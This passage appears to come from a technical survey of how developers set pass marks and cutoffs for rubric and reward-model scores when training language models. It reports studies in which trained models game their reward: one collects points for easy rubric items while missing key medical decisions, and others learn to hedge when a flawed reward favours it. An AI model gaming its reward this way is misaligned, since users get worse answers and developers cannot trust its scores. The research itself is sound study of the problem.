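Gunjal and colleagues trained on a similar sum. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding known pitfalls 0.9. On their prompt about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive over four hours, a response that never recommends the safe dose but meets the other six criteria would score 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81.

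They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked somewhat better than the sum, and on HealthBench it beat ratings made without a rubric by up to a relative 31%. The weights seemed to matter little, since a model trained without them scored 38.8% and one trained with them scored 37.2%. A model trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. Both methods still train the model to get the highest score, so they are maximizing targets with a more detailed scale.

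*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the best direct evidence on how to combine marks. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, then graded it on two parts of HealthBench. Its score on the criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to game the rubrics by collecting points for easy items while missing the important decision.

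The researchers sorted the same criteria into a few groups without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it held. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 35.0 on the conversation-specific criteria and 36.8 on the consensus criteria. This is better than the sum on both, but well below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a strong group can make up for a failed one.

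Requiring a response to meet all criteria at once can make training harder. If a model meets each of ten criteria half the time, independently, it meets all ten about once in 1,000 responses, and the other 999 give it nothing to learn from. Improving on one criterion raises the expected reward only in proportion to the probability that the other nine hold. Requiring criteria to hold together only within small groups is a compromise between this rule and a plain sum over the criteria.

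A rubric can also set the boundary with a gate, a condition that a response must meet to receive any reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, gives zero if any mandatory requirement fails. Responses that pass the gate receive a score computed as a weighted sum. The gate separates passing responses from failing ones, but the weighted sum still favors the highest-scoring response among those that pass.

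Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, use a threshold on the number of criteria met. Each of their 2,500 Chinese medical cases has 30 yes/no criteria. A response that meets s of them receives

max(0, s − 9) / 21.

Meeting nine of the 30 criteria gives a score of 0, meeting ten gives about 0.05, and meeting all 30 gives 1. The 11 models tested met 40% to 52% of the criteria on average but scored 18% to 33% on this measure.

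True pass marks are more common in selecting training data. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) had an existing model attempt research tasks and selected attempts for a new model to imitate. They kept only attempts with a perfect rubric score on tasks with verifiable answers, and any attempt above a fixed cutoff on open-ended reports. Scoring well above the cutoff gave an attempt no advantage over one that just cleared it.

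| System | How the marks combine | Role of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | sum of positive and negative points | no pass mark |
| Gunjal and colleagues | weighted sum or one overall rating | no pass mark |
| ProRubric | all criteria in a group must hold, then groups add up | pass mark within each group |
| *Bank-World* | mandatory criteria, then a weighted sum | minimum, with more credit above it |
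| Zheng and colleagues | count, with no credit below 10 of 30 | minimum, with more credit above it |
| Xie and colleagues, when selecting data | rubric score with a cutoff | true pass mark |

A developer can turn any of these scores into an acceptable set by adding a cutoff and ignoring differences above it. The four good toasts then tie, which is the correct result for an acceptable-set target. Ties are a problem for a maximizer, which needs a ranking, and rubric researchers usually regard them as one. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), for example, lists the large number of ties as a weakness of counting met criteria.

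### Rubrics for creative writing

Criteria are hardest to write for creative requests. The best-known early attempt is *Art or Artifice?* (2024), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues. It adapts the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use to measure creativity in people, into 14 yes/no tests for short stories. These cover Torrance's four dimensions of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. One test is whether a story avoids clichés.

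Ten experienced writers applied the tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and others by the language models of the time. The models' stories passed between a third and a tenth as many tests as the professionals' stories. When language models applied the tests themselves, their marks did not correlate positively with the experts'. The models are now several generations old, so neither result describes current systems. The tests also give each story a count of passes but don't set how many passes make a story good enough.

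Later work has mostly moved from scoring finished stories to training models to write. Chen and colleagues describe Writing-Zero, which trains a judge to compare pairs of texts using stated writing principles, and ACE-RL, which generates new criteria for each instruction. Writing-Zero's judge ranks texts but doesn't set a boundary between passing and failing.

On the writing tasks in the ProRubric experiments, the plain weighted sum did no obvious harm. Training with it raised the small model's score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, from 49.2 to 64.6, while ProRubric raised it to 67.1. Two other language models, which saw no rubric, preferred the writing of the model trained with the sum to that of the untrained model in more than 98% of comparisons. A single flaw may be less likely to ruin a story than a medical answer. But all the judges were language models, and none of these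 scores measures variety.

### QUEST's inflated scores

Yes/no marks are crude for qualities such as insight, but adding a third level for "partly met" does not necessarily make scores more informative. While building QUEST, a family of models that search the web and write research reports, Xie and colleagues had a judge give each criterion 0 for not satisfied, 0.5 for partly satisfied or 1 for satisfied. Roughly half of the resulting scores were about 1, which made it very hard to tell good reports from poor ones. The researchers suspected that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare a report with.

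Their next version compared each report with one by a stronger model and recorded a loss, a tie or a win. QUEST's early reports were consistently worse, so nearly all of them lost and the scores collapsed towards zero.

In the final design the judge reads both reports together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If J(y) is the new report's weighted total and J(ref) is the reference report's, the final score is

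J(y) / (J(y) + J(ref)).

A report whose total equals the reference report's scores 0.5. The cutoff for keeping a report as training data was 0.475, so its total had to be at least 0.475/0.525, or about 90%, of the reference report's.

A score that reaches its maximum half the time can be right for an acceptable-set target, since a pass/fail test should pass half the reports if half are good enough. But poor reports apparently received full marks too. *Agent-ValueBench* found a milder form of this error, as its judge's most common mistake was to give full marks where the psychologists gave half. However, on six of the seven sets of graded criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than people did.

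Comparison also makes the boundary depend on the reference. A report now passes if it is nearly as good as the reference, so weak reports pass if the reference is weak. This resembles the comparative standard that Hurka distinguishes from an absolute one. To set the boundary for a toast this way, a developer would need a reference that is barely good enough, and would have to make sure that the judge assessed how good a toast was rather than how closely it resembled the reference.

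### Borrowing a pass mark from examinations

None of this determines how many criteria a response should have to meet. Examination boards face the same problem when they need a defensible pass mark for, say, a medical licensing exam. One widely used procedure is the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. It usually works as follows.

1. The board assembles a panel of people who know the subject and the candidates.
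2. The panel agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
3. For each question, every panellist estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly. Many find it easier to imagine 100 such candidates and guess how many would succeed.
4. The board adds up each panellist's estimates and averages the totals across the panel. The result is the provisional pass mark.
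5. The panellists discuss their largest disagreements, often with data on how real candidates performed, and revise their estimates. The board then recalculates the mark.

For responses, the panel would imagine a borderline one, only just good enough to send. Suppose the panel's average estimates for the toast rubric are these.

| Criterion | Share of borderline toasts that would meet it |
|---|---|
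| Suits a retirement | 1.00 |
| Fits on one line | 0.90 |
| Sounds warm | 0.70 |
| Easy to say aloud | 0.60 |
| No grammatical errors | 0.80 |

The estimates add up to 4.0, so the pass mark is four of five. The wedding toast meets four criteria and passes, because the method sets only a total and has no rule about which criteria may fail. But the panel thinks that every borderline toast would suit a retirement, so a toast that doesn't is below the borderline, whatever its other merits. Any criterion with an estimate of 1.00 should therefore be mandatory.

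The pass mark also needs adjusting for the judge's errors. Exam questions often have an answer key, whereas a model judge makes some mistakes on every criterion. If a borderline toast meets four of the five criteria on average and the judge is right 80% of the time, the judge will mark an average of 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.4 criteria as met, so a pass mark of four would be stricter than the panel intended.

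The contrasting-groups method, another standard procedure, avoids this problem. Experts first sort real candidates into those who deserve to pass and those who don't, without looking at their scores. The board then chooses the passing mark that best separates the two groups. This method probably suits language models better than the Angoff method. A developer can easily generate hundreds of toasts, ask people which ones they would accept, and see how the judge scores each group. The resulting cutoff already accounts for the judge's usual errors.

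Zheng and colleagues cite this tradition for their threshold of 10 criteria out of 30, but their procedure was simpler and did not contrast acceptable answers with unacceptable ones. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked them against the rubrics. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which the researchers rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the answers fell below the threshold. If those answers were good enough for patients, the threshold is too high for a boundary of acceptability. Zheng and colleagues describe it as an anchor for coverage, not as a standard of clinical safety.

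## Setting the boundary with a cutoff on reward scores

A reward model scores responses without an explicit list of criteria. This makes it useful for qualities that are hard to turn into yes/no questions, and it avoids the work of writing a rubric for every prompt. The developer still has to choose the lowest score that counts as acceptable.

### Fixed, quantile and margin cutoffs

A fixed cutoff accepts every response that scores at least c, with the same c for every prompt. A quantile cutoff accepts a chosen fraction of the drafts for each prompt, such as the top quarter. A margin cutoff accepts every response that scores within m of the best one found.

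A fixed cutoff of 0.75 defines the set of four good toasts. The median score for the toast prompt is 0.80, because y1 scores 0.80 and makes up 60% of the reference model's replies. A quantile cutoff that accepts only scores above the median keeps y2 and y4 but rejects y1 and y3, the two versions of the alarm-clock joke. A margin cutoff set 0.03 below y2's score keeps y1, y2 and y4 but rejects y3, so it accepts only one version of the joke.

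Prompts also vary in difficulty. Suppose 95 of 100 drafts are good on an easy prompt and 5 of 100 on a hard one, and the reward model scores every good draft above every bad one.

| Cutoff | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in the right place | accepts the 95 good drafts | accepts the 5 good drafts |
| Top quarter | accepts 25 and rejects 70 good drafts | accepts the 5 good drafts and 20 bad ones |
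| Margin below the best | accepts most good drafts if the margin is wide enough | accepts good drafts if there are any, and otherwise the best of the bad ones |

With only ten drafts for the hard prompt, there is a 60% chance that none is good. In that case, the fixed cutoff accepts nothing, which alerts the developer to draw again or warn the user. A quantile cutoff still accepts some of these bad drafts, though the steady number it accepts is convenient for training.

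### Why scores may not compare across prompts

The fixed cutoff looks best in the table, but it assumes that a given score means the same quality on every prompt. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

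P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Training adjusts the scores r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If you add 5 to every score for one prompt, these probabilities stay the same, so the comparisons can't determine how high the scores for that prompt should be overall. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device. A network trained on many prompts will probably score similar prompts on similar scales, but a developer should check this before using one cutoff for all prompts.

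A margin is easier to interpret because the formula converts it into a rate of preference. A lead of ln 3, or about 1.1, means that people prefer the better response 75% of the time, a rate that psychologists commonly use to define a just noticeable difference. A response within that margin would win at least a quarter of its comparisons against the best response, which is a reasonable argument for accepting it. On this scale, people would prefer the alarm-clock joke to the wedding toast only 62% of the time, so the toast scores must be on a different scale.

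### Reward models that separate equally good responses

Even within one prompt, scores can differ for no good reason. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, used two reward models to score eight answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", six of which were correct. Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −1.3, and gave Juan Sebastián Cabal, who won the men's doubles, −15.4. Cabal's partner, Robert Farah, scored −19.3, below Jack Sock, who did not win a title there that year. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between Djokovic and Cabal implies that people would prefer Djokovic's name to Cabal's at odds of about 1.3 million to one.

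Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity and measure it separately from the ability to tell good responses from bad ones. Let u(y) be the true quality of a response, and let ε be a tolerance below which a difference in score counts as a tie. They define

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b) )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b) ).

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. On the Wimbledon prompt, with a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. Common benchmarks mostly use pairs in which one response is better, so they barely test specificity.

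A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be oversensitive. To prove this, the researchers assume that true quality comes in whole-number levels and that the score is

r(y) = s·u(y) + d + η(y), with |η(y)| < s/2.

Here s is the gap in score between neighbouring levels, d is an offset, and η is the part of the score unrelated to quality, such as a bonus for a certain style. Because η is always less than half the gap, every response on a higher level outscores every response on a lower one. But two responses on the same level almost never get the same score, and a model in training can learn to raise η instead of u.

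A larger tolerance turns some of these false differences into ties, but it also hides some real ones. If η is spread evenly over its range and ε is measured in units of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. If there are only two levels, a single threshold halfway between them does better. It ties all responses at the same level and separates the good ones from the bad without error. A threshold through the middle of a level would separate half of the pairs at that level. The result shows that a good threshold exists, but the developer still has to locate it.

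Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse bell-shaped noise, which makes the levels overlap, so every threshold makes some mistakes. A threshold still gives a higher average than raw scores, but the difference can be small. When the gap between levels is twice the noise's standard deviation, their formulas give an average of 0.72 for the best-placed threshold and 0.68 for raw scores at the best tolerance. Discriminative ability alone is lower with the threshold, at 0.71, than with raw scores and no tolerance, at 0.92.

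### Grouping scores with dropout

The true levels are unknown in practice, so the researchers' algorithm, reward clustering, estimates them from the scores of a batch of responses to the same prompt. It needs no extra training.

1. The reward model scores each response.
2. It scores each response four more times with a random 2% of its network switched off. This technique, Monte Carlo dropout, gives a rough estimate of how uncertain each score is.
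3. For each pair of responses, the algorithm computes the probability that their rewards differ by less than a width Δ:

 P(|r_i − r_j| < Δ) = Φ((Δ − g)/v) − Φ((−Δ − g)/v),

 where g is the difference between the two scores, v² is the sum of their estimated variances and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. The algorithm merges responses into clusters, on the condition that every pair in a cluster has a probability above a minimum p*.
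5. Each cluster gets a whole-number reward according to the rank of its average score.

The researchers chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 and p* was 0.8. The results were almost the same with 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout samples, which suggests that the choice of Δ matters more than a precise estimate of uncertainty.

Clustering can't correct a wrong ranking. With Δ = 10 and little dropout noise, clustering the Wimbledon scores would group Cabal and Farah with the two wrong names. The output is still a ranking, so a developer would also need a cutoff on the clusters to get an acceptable set.

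### Does clustering help?

The researchers first tested four reward models on the Ties portion of RewardBench 2, where each prompt can have several correct answers and has at least three incorrect ones. They treated all correct answers as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad, and set the tolerance for each prompt at 10% of its score range.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered |
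|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Clustering improved the average of the two measures for every model. A median cutoff, which is a type of quantile cutoff, did worse than the raw scores. Its specificity was about 60%, but its discriminative ability was only 66% to 68%. This is expected when the share of correct answers varies from prompt to prompt.

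The benchmark's own accuracy measure matters more for an acceptable set. It counts a prompt as correct only if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. Clustering lowered this accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. Viswanathan and colleagues call the loss of discriminative ability modest, which is fair for average pairs, but no later cutoff can separate a good response from a bad one once their scores are tied.

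The second experiment tested whether clustering stops a model from exploiting a flaw in the reward. The researchers trained reward models on preference pairs. In most pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the responses were equally correct, but one used hedging words such as "possibly" and was labeled as the better response. The researchers then trained language models on the reward models' scores.

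When 20% of the pairs rewarded hedging, a model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and eventually followed instructions less well. Its answer to one riddle was a casino, possibly a nightclub, but likely a casino. Training on clustered rewards limited the hedging and preserved task performance. Clipping the most extreme 20% of rewards worked well when only 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging, but failed badly when 20% of them did.

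In the last experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models on about 60,000 prompts without answers, half of them from real chatbot conversations. They tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder problems) and IFEval. The table gives the score for the raw reward first and the clustered reward second, each averaged over three runs with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01).

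| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 47.2 | 77.5 |
| Skywork V1 | 77.0 → 84.4 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 52.6 → 55.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 56.6 → 83.3 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 77.9 → 79.1 |
| GRM | 68.5 → 76.2 | 39.5 → 45.9 | 43.5 → 63.0 |
| ArmoRM | 3.6 → 2.2 | 19.1 → 38.0 | 53.0 → 77.8 |

Many of the gains are reductions in the damage done by training. With GRM, for example, clustering raised the IFEval score by almost 20 points over raw rewards, but the model would have scored higher with no further training. A stronger penalty (β = 0.05) reduced the harm from raw rewards and shrank most differences, although clustering still raised the MATH score with ArmoRM from 20.8 to 45.1.

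Viswanathan and colleagues report 10 significant improvements and no significant losses in 24 comparisons. This is encouraging, but with only three runs, a real loss could easily go undetected. For example, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, one collapsed run lowered the MATH score from 51.6 to 33.4, but the runs varied too much for the drop to count as significant. The experiments, all on one base model, support clustering as a protection against flawed rewards. None measured the variety of the model's responses, so they do not show whether clustering reduces diversity collapse.

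### Does quality come in levels?

The threshold result assumes a finite number of quality levels. Viswanathan and colleagues consider this realistic because people can perceive only differences in quality above a certain size, and because there are best and worst possible responses. The limit on perception is real, but it doesn't by itself divide quality into a finite number of levels.

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory of preference for people who can't perceive small differences. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) repeats Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagines 401 cups, from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent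 between them, but prefers the first cup to the last.

Indifference is therefore not transitive. If cups that taste the same always belonged to the same level, all 401 would be on one level, and the person would have no preference between the first and the last. Any division into levels has to separate two cups that nobody can tell apart. Jamison and Lau (1973) point out in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that the usual economic theory of choice avoids this problem by assuming almost perfect discrimination. A continuous reward score has the same implausible precision.

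Luce replaced the usual ranking with a semiorder, which allows for a limit on perception. Writing ≻ for "is noticeably better than", a semiorder satisfies these conditions for any options w, x, y and z:

- x ≻ x is never true.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, a relation is a semiorder exactly when there are scores u and a positive threshold δ such that

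x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Suzuki treats choosing with such a threshold as a typical form of satisficing. Unlike Simon's aspiration level, this standard is comparative, since an option only has to be close enough to its rivals.

In the toast example, let δ be 0.03. Then y1, at 0.80, is indistinguishable from both y2, at 0.82, and y3, at 0.78, but y3 is noticeably worse than y2. A margin cutoff rejects y3 if the developer takes y2 as the best toast, but accepts it if the developer takes y1 as the best.

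The toast chosen as best can easily vary. With three drafts from the reference model, there is a 51% chance that none is y2. Any y3 among them will then pass. With ten drafts, the chance of missing y2 falls to 11%, so drawing more drafts tends to exclude y3 even with the same margin. A human judge who can't distinguish y1 from y2 may also name y1 as the best when both are present. The developer can prevent this by accepting a draft only if no other draft is noticeably better, but the result still depends on which drafts are drawn.

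Clustering has the same problem. With Δ = 0.03 and no dropout noise, y2 and y3 can't share a cluster, so the algorithm has to split the four good toasts. It could group y1 either with y2 and y4 or with y3, because the two options are equally close under the merging rule. If y1 joins y2 and y4, the two versions of the alarm-clock joke get different rewards.

None of this matters much when the scores have a wide gap. Any fixed cutoff between 0.30 and 0.78 accepts the same four toasts. The assumption of levels is therefore reasonable for the Wimbledon prompt, where a name is right or wrong, provided the reward model's scores separate the two. Story quality probably varies more gradually, so any cutoff will separate some pairs that readers consider equally good.

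### Getting the cutoff from human labels

People can supply a margin by saying when two responses are equally good. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no place for such an answer. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, notes that models trained this way often give tied pairs substantially different scores. It uses an extended model with a parameter k > 1 that makes ties more likely as it grows. In the usual version of that model,

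P(a judged better than b) = 1 / (1 + k · exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

and a tie takes whatever probability is left after the two possible wins. With k = 5, the value in *Reward Lightning*, two responses with equal scores tie two-thirds of the time. A response needs a lead of ln 5, or about 1.6, before people call it better half the time. So ln k works much like Luce's noticeable difference, and a developer could estimate it from how often people declare ties.

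There is less evidence for language models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties but notes that it had no preference data in which people had marked ties. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses human labels of how much better one response is, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", to learn where the boundaries between these grades fall on the scale of score differences. Its predictions were within one grade of the human label about 85% of the time. This is a lenient test, since a prediction of "slightly better" counts as correct even when the person chose the next grade up.

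Labels for ties and grades still describe differences, so they can't determine a fixed cutoff. For that, people have to judge responses one at a time and say whether each is good enough. A reward model can learn from these answers through

P(y judged good enough) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(y))).

Adding 5 to every score now changes the predictions, so the labels determine where zero is. A score of 0 means that half of the judges would accept the response. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, also uses labels that mark single responses as desirable or undesirable. It trains the language model directly, so the developer has no separate cutoff to inspect.

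A developer can also keep an existing reward model, label a sample of responses as accept or reject, and apply the contrasting-groups method to their scores. Methods that calibrate a threshold for a returned set of answers need similar labels. If the best cutoff varies a lot between kinds of prompt, the developer can score a barely acceptable response to each prompt and accept any response that scores at least as high. This cancels any offset that applies equally to all responses to a prompt.

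Absolute labels depend on how strict each judge is, a problem that comparisons mostly avoid. A strict judge and a lenient one may agree that y2 is better than y3 but disagree about whether y3 is good enough. The developer therefore needs several judges per response and a rule for how many must accept it. Requiring nine in ten judges to accept a toast will probably exclude more of the unusual ones than requiring a simple majority.

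## Learning which answers are acceptable from examples

Collecting accept and reject labels takes work, and a developer often has only examples of good answers, such as a file of toasts that people have given. Each example, or demonstration, shows that one response is acceptable but not whether any other response is. A learner can often use demonstrations to produce an acceptable answer to a new prompt, but learning the whole acceptable set is much harder and sometimes impossible.

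### A list of possible rules

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study the easier task in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. An unknown rule determines which responses are acceptable for each prompt. The learner has a finite list R of candidate rules that includes the true one. It sees m training prompts, each with one acceptable response from a demonstrator, and then answers new prompts of the same kind. It succeeds if at most a fraction ε of its new answers are unacceptable.

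The demonstrator can choose among the acceptable responses in any way, so even one rule is compatible with a huge number of demonstrators. If the rule accepts four toasts for a prompt, a demonstrator who picks evenly from some nonempty subset of them has 15 possible subsets. Over 100 such prompts, that makes 15¹⁰⁰ possible demonstrators. Assuming a short list of possible rules is therefore much weaker than assuming a short list of possible demonstrators.

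### How maximum likelihood can fail

Supervised fine-tuning on human examples or a model's own filtered samples uses maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the training responses as probable as possible. This works well if the demonstrator comes from a small known class, but Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail when only the list of possible rules for which answers are acceptable is small.

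The toast prompt can illustrate their counterexample. Suppose the true rule accepts y1, y2, y3 and y4, while a false candidate accepts only y1 and the wedding toast, y5. The developer assumes that under either rule, the demonstrator is equally likely to give any of the accepted toasts. In fact, the demonstrator always gives y1 because they like its alarm-clock joke.

| | True rule | False rule |
|---|---|---|
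| Accepted toasts | y1, y2, y3, y4 | y1, y5 |
| Probability of one demonstration of y1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of ten such demonstrations | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Maximum likelihood selects the false rule, so the model produces wedding congratulations for half of all retirees. More data makes this worse because each demonstration doubles the false rule's advantage. Yet both rules accept y1, so a model that always returned y1 would never make a mistake.

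In the general construction, the false rule accepts s responses, the true rule accepts s + 1, and the only response both accept is the one the demonstrator gives. With s = 100, the model is right 1% of the time, no matter how many demonstrations it is trained on.

The error comes from assuming that the demonstrator chooses evenly. A demonstrator who did choose evenly among the four good toasts would soon give one that the false rule rejects. A developer might therefore drop this assumption and let the model use any distribution over the responses a rule accepts. The model would then learn to return y1 on this prompt, which is fine, but the likelihood would no longer constrain its answers to new prompts.

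Joshi and colleagues give an example with two answers, 0 and 1. A strict rule accepts only 0 on every prompt, and a lenient rule accepts both. If every demonstration is 0, a model that answers 0 on the training prompts and 1 on all others has the highest possible likelihood. If the strict rule is true, this model is wrong on every new prompt. A real network would almost certainly keep answering 0. The theorem shows that its success would depend on how networks generalize, because the likelihood doesn't favour 0 on new prompts.

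### An algorithm that makes few mistakes

Joshi and colleagues propose a different algorithm, which keeps a weight for every candidate rule. When the demonstrations are always correct, it works as follows.

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. For each prompt, return the response that has the most weight behind it, counting the weights of all the rules that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstration, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
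4. Double the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the response returned in step 2.

The last step is surprising because the algorithm never receives feedback on whether its own response was acceptable. It gives more weight to the rules that disagreed with that response, in case they were right.

The total weight can never rise. The returned response had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one. So the rules that accept only the demonstration, whose weight doubles, add no more than the algorithm removes from the rules that accept only the returned response. Meanwhile, every real mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. After M mistakes the true rule has a weight of at least 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total |R|, so

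M ≤ log₂|R|.

With 1,024 rules, the algorithm makes at most ten mistakes on any sequence of prompts. Without step 4, it would be a simple majority vote among the surviving rules, which can make 511 mistakes in the worst case.

To answer new prompts after training, the learner runs through the demonstrations once, saves the weights at every step and uses a randomly chosen saved version for each prompt. The number of demonstrations it needs is proportional to

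(log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where δ is the accepted probability that training fails. Neither the number of possible responses nor the size of the acceptable set appears in this formula. If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes and the learner only has to do nearly as well, the general guarantee grows with 1/ε² instead.

log₂|R| can still be large. If each candidate rule is a setting of a neural network with N parameters of 32 bits, it can be as high as 32N, or 224 billion for a network with seven billion parameters. The algorithm would also have to keep a weight for every possible setting, which is impossible. Joshi and colleagues suggest that practical approximations may exist, but leave open which rules to use and whether the approach would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

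The algorithm also aims to return a single acceptable answer. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is usually the right goal, as in a mathematics olympiad, where any complete proof earns full marks. Where the distribution of answers matters, they would prefer a fuller response that reflects the uncertainty. That is reasonable for a disputed question of fact, but it doesn't help when ten people each want one slogan and all get the same one.

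### Whole sets, checks and demonstrations

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with two other kinds of feedback. A learner with full-set feedback sees every acceptable answer to each training prompt. A learner with bandit feedback proposes one answer per prompt and finds out whether it is acceptable. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a finite number of examples must be enough to reach any chosen error rate with any chosen confidence below certainty.

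Demonstrations can be far less informative than a single check of whether an answer is acceptable. Suppose an office has three kinds of retirement toast (thanks, a joke and a travel wish) and may follow one of two customs.

- Under the first, thanks are acceptable for everyone, along with either a joke or a wish, depending on the colleague.
- Under the second, jokes and wishes are both acceptable for everyone, and thanks never are.

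If the demonstrator never gives thanks, the demonstrations can look identical under both customs. For a new colleague, thanks are safe under the first custom but wrong under the second, while a joke is safe under the second but may be wrong under the first. Nothing about earlier colleagues shows which kind of toast the new one needs, so if the number of colleagues is unlimited, no number of demonstrations is enough. Checking whether one thank-you toast is acceptable shows the learner which custom applies, and it can then give thanks to everyone or jokes to everyone.

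This doesn't contradict the logarithmic guarantee, which applies only when the list of rules is finite. With 1,000 colleagues there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1 rules, so the guarantee allows about 1,000 mistakes, one for each colleague.

Hanneke and colleagues prove a general condition for when every prompt has at most ℓ acceptable answers. A class of rules is learnable from demonstrations exactly when its intersections are learnable from full sets of acceptable answers. Each intersection combines up to ℓ + 1 of the rules and accepts only the answers they share. Intersections matter because a demonstrator can stick to answers that several rules share, and the learner then has to find answers that suit all of them. In the office example, the two customs share only the joke or wish that suits each colleague, which the learner can't predict.

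Even when learning is possible, the number of examples needed can vary greatly. The table shows how bounds on this number grow as the target error rate ε shrinks, when the number of possible answers is finite. It omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on the complexity of the class.

| Feedback on each training prompt | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Every acceptable answer | 1/ε |
| A check on one proposed answer | k/ε, where k is the number of possible answers |
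| One acceptable answer | 1/ε^ℓ |

With three acceptable answers per prompt, cutting the error rate to a tenth can take 1,000 times as many demonstrations, but only ten times as many examples if each gives the full set of acceptable answers. Hanneke and colleagues prove that some classes need this many demonstrations, though others need far fewer.

The factor k arises because the learner proposes answers at random. Random guessing would not work for text, but a pretrained model can presumably propose plausible answers and make far better use of its checks.

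The limit ℓ on the number of acceptable answers is harder to interpret for language. A request for a story has a vast number of acceptable wordings, so the bound is useful only if the learner counts answers with the same meaning as one. If the number of acceptable answers has no fixed limit, some classes are still learnable, but Hanneke and colleagues show that no measure of a broad standard type, computed from finite parts of a class, can separate them from the rest.

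### More demonstrations or more attempts

Several demonstrations for the same prompt reveal more of the set if the demonstrator varies its answers. Suppose the demonstrations follow the filtered reference distribution from the toast example, in which the travel wish y4 has probability 0.022. There is an 80% chance that y4 is missing from ten demonstrations and an 11% chance that it is missing from 100. The wedding toast never appears, but the learner can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether it is unacceptable or just rarer than y4.

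Giving a model several attempts at test time helps in a different way. Under a pass@k measure, the model returns k responses and succeeds if at least one is correct. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) compares the best of k responses with a single response from an imperfect demonstrator.

A prompt with two possible answers, only one of which is correct, illustrates the benefit of a second attempt. Suppose the demonstrator gives the correct answer 52% of the time, and the learner has to come within one percentage point of that rate. With one attempt, the learner has to work out which answer the demonstrator gives slightly more often, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. With two attempts, it can return both answers and needs no demonstrations.

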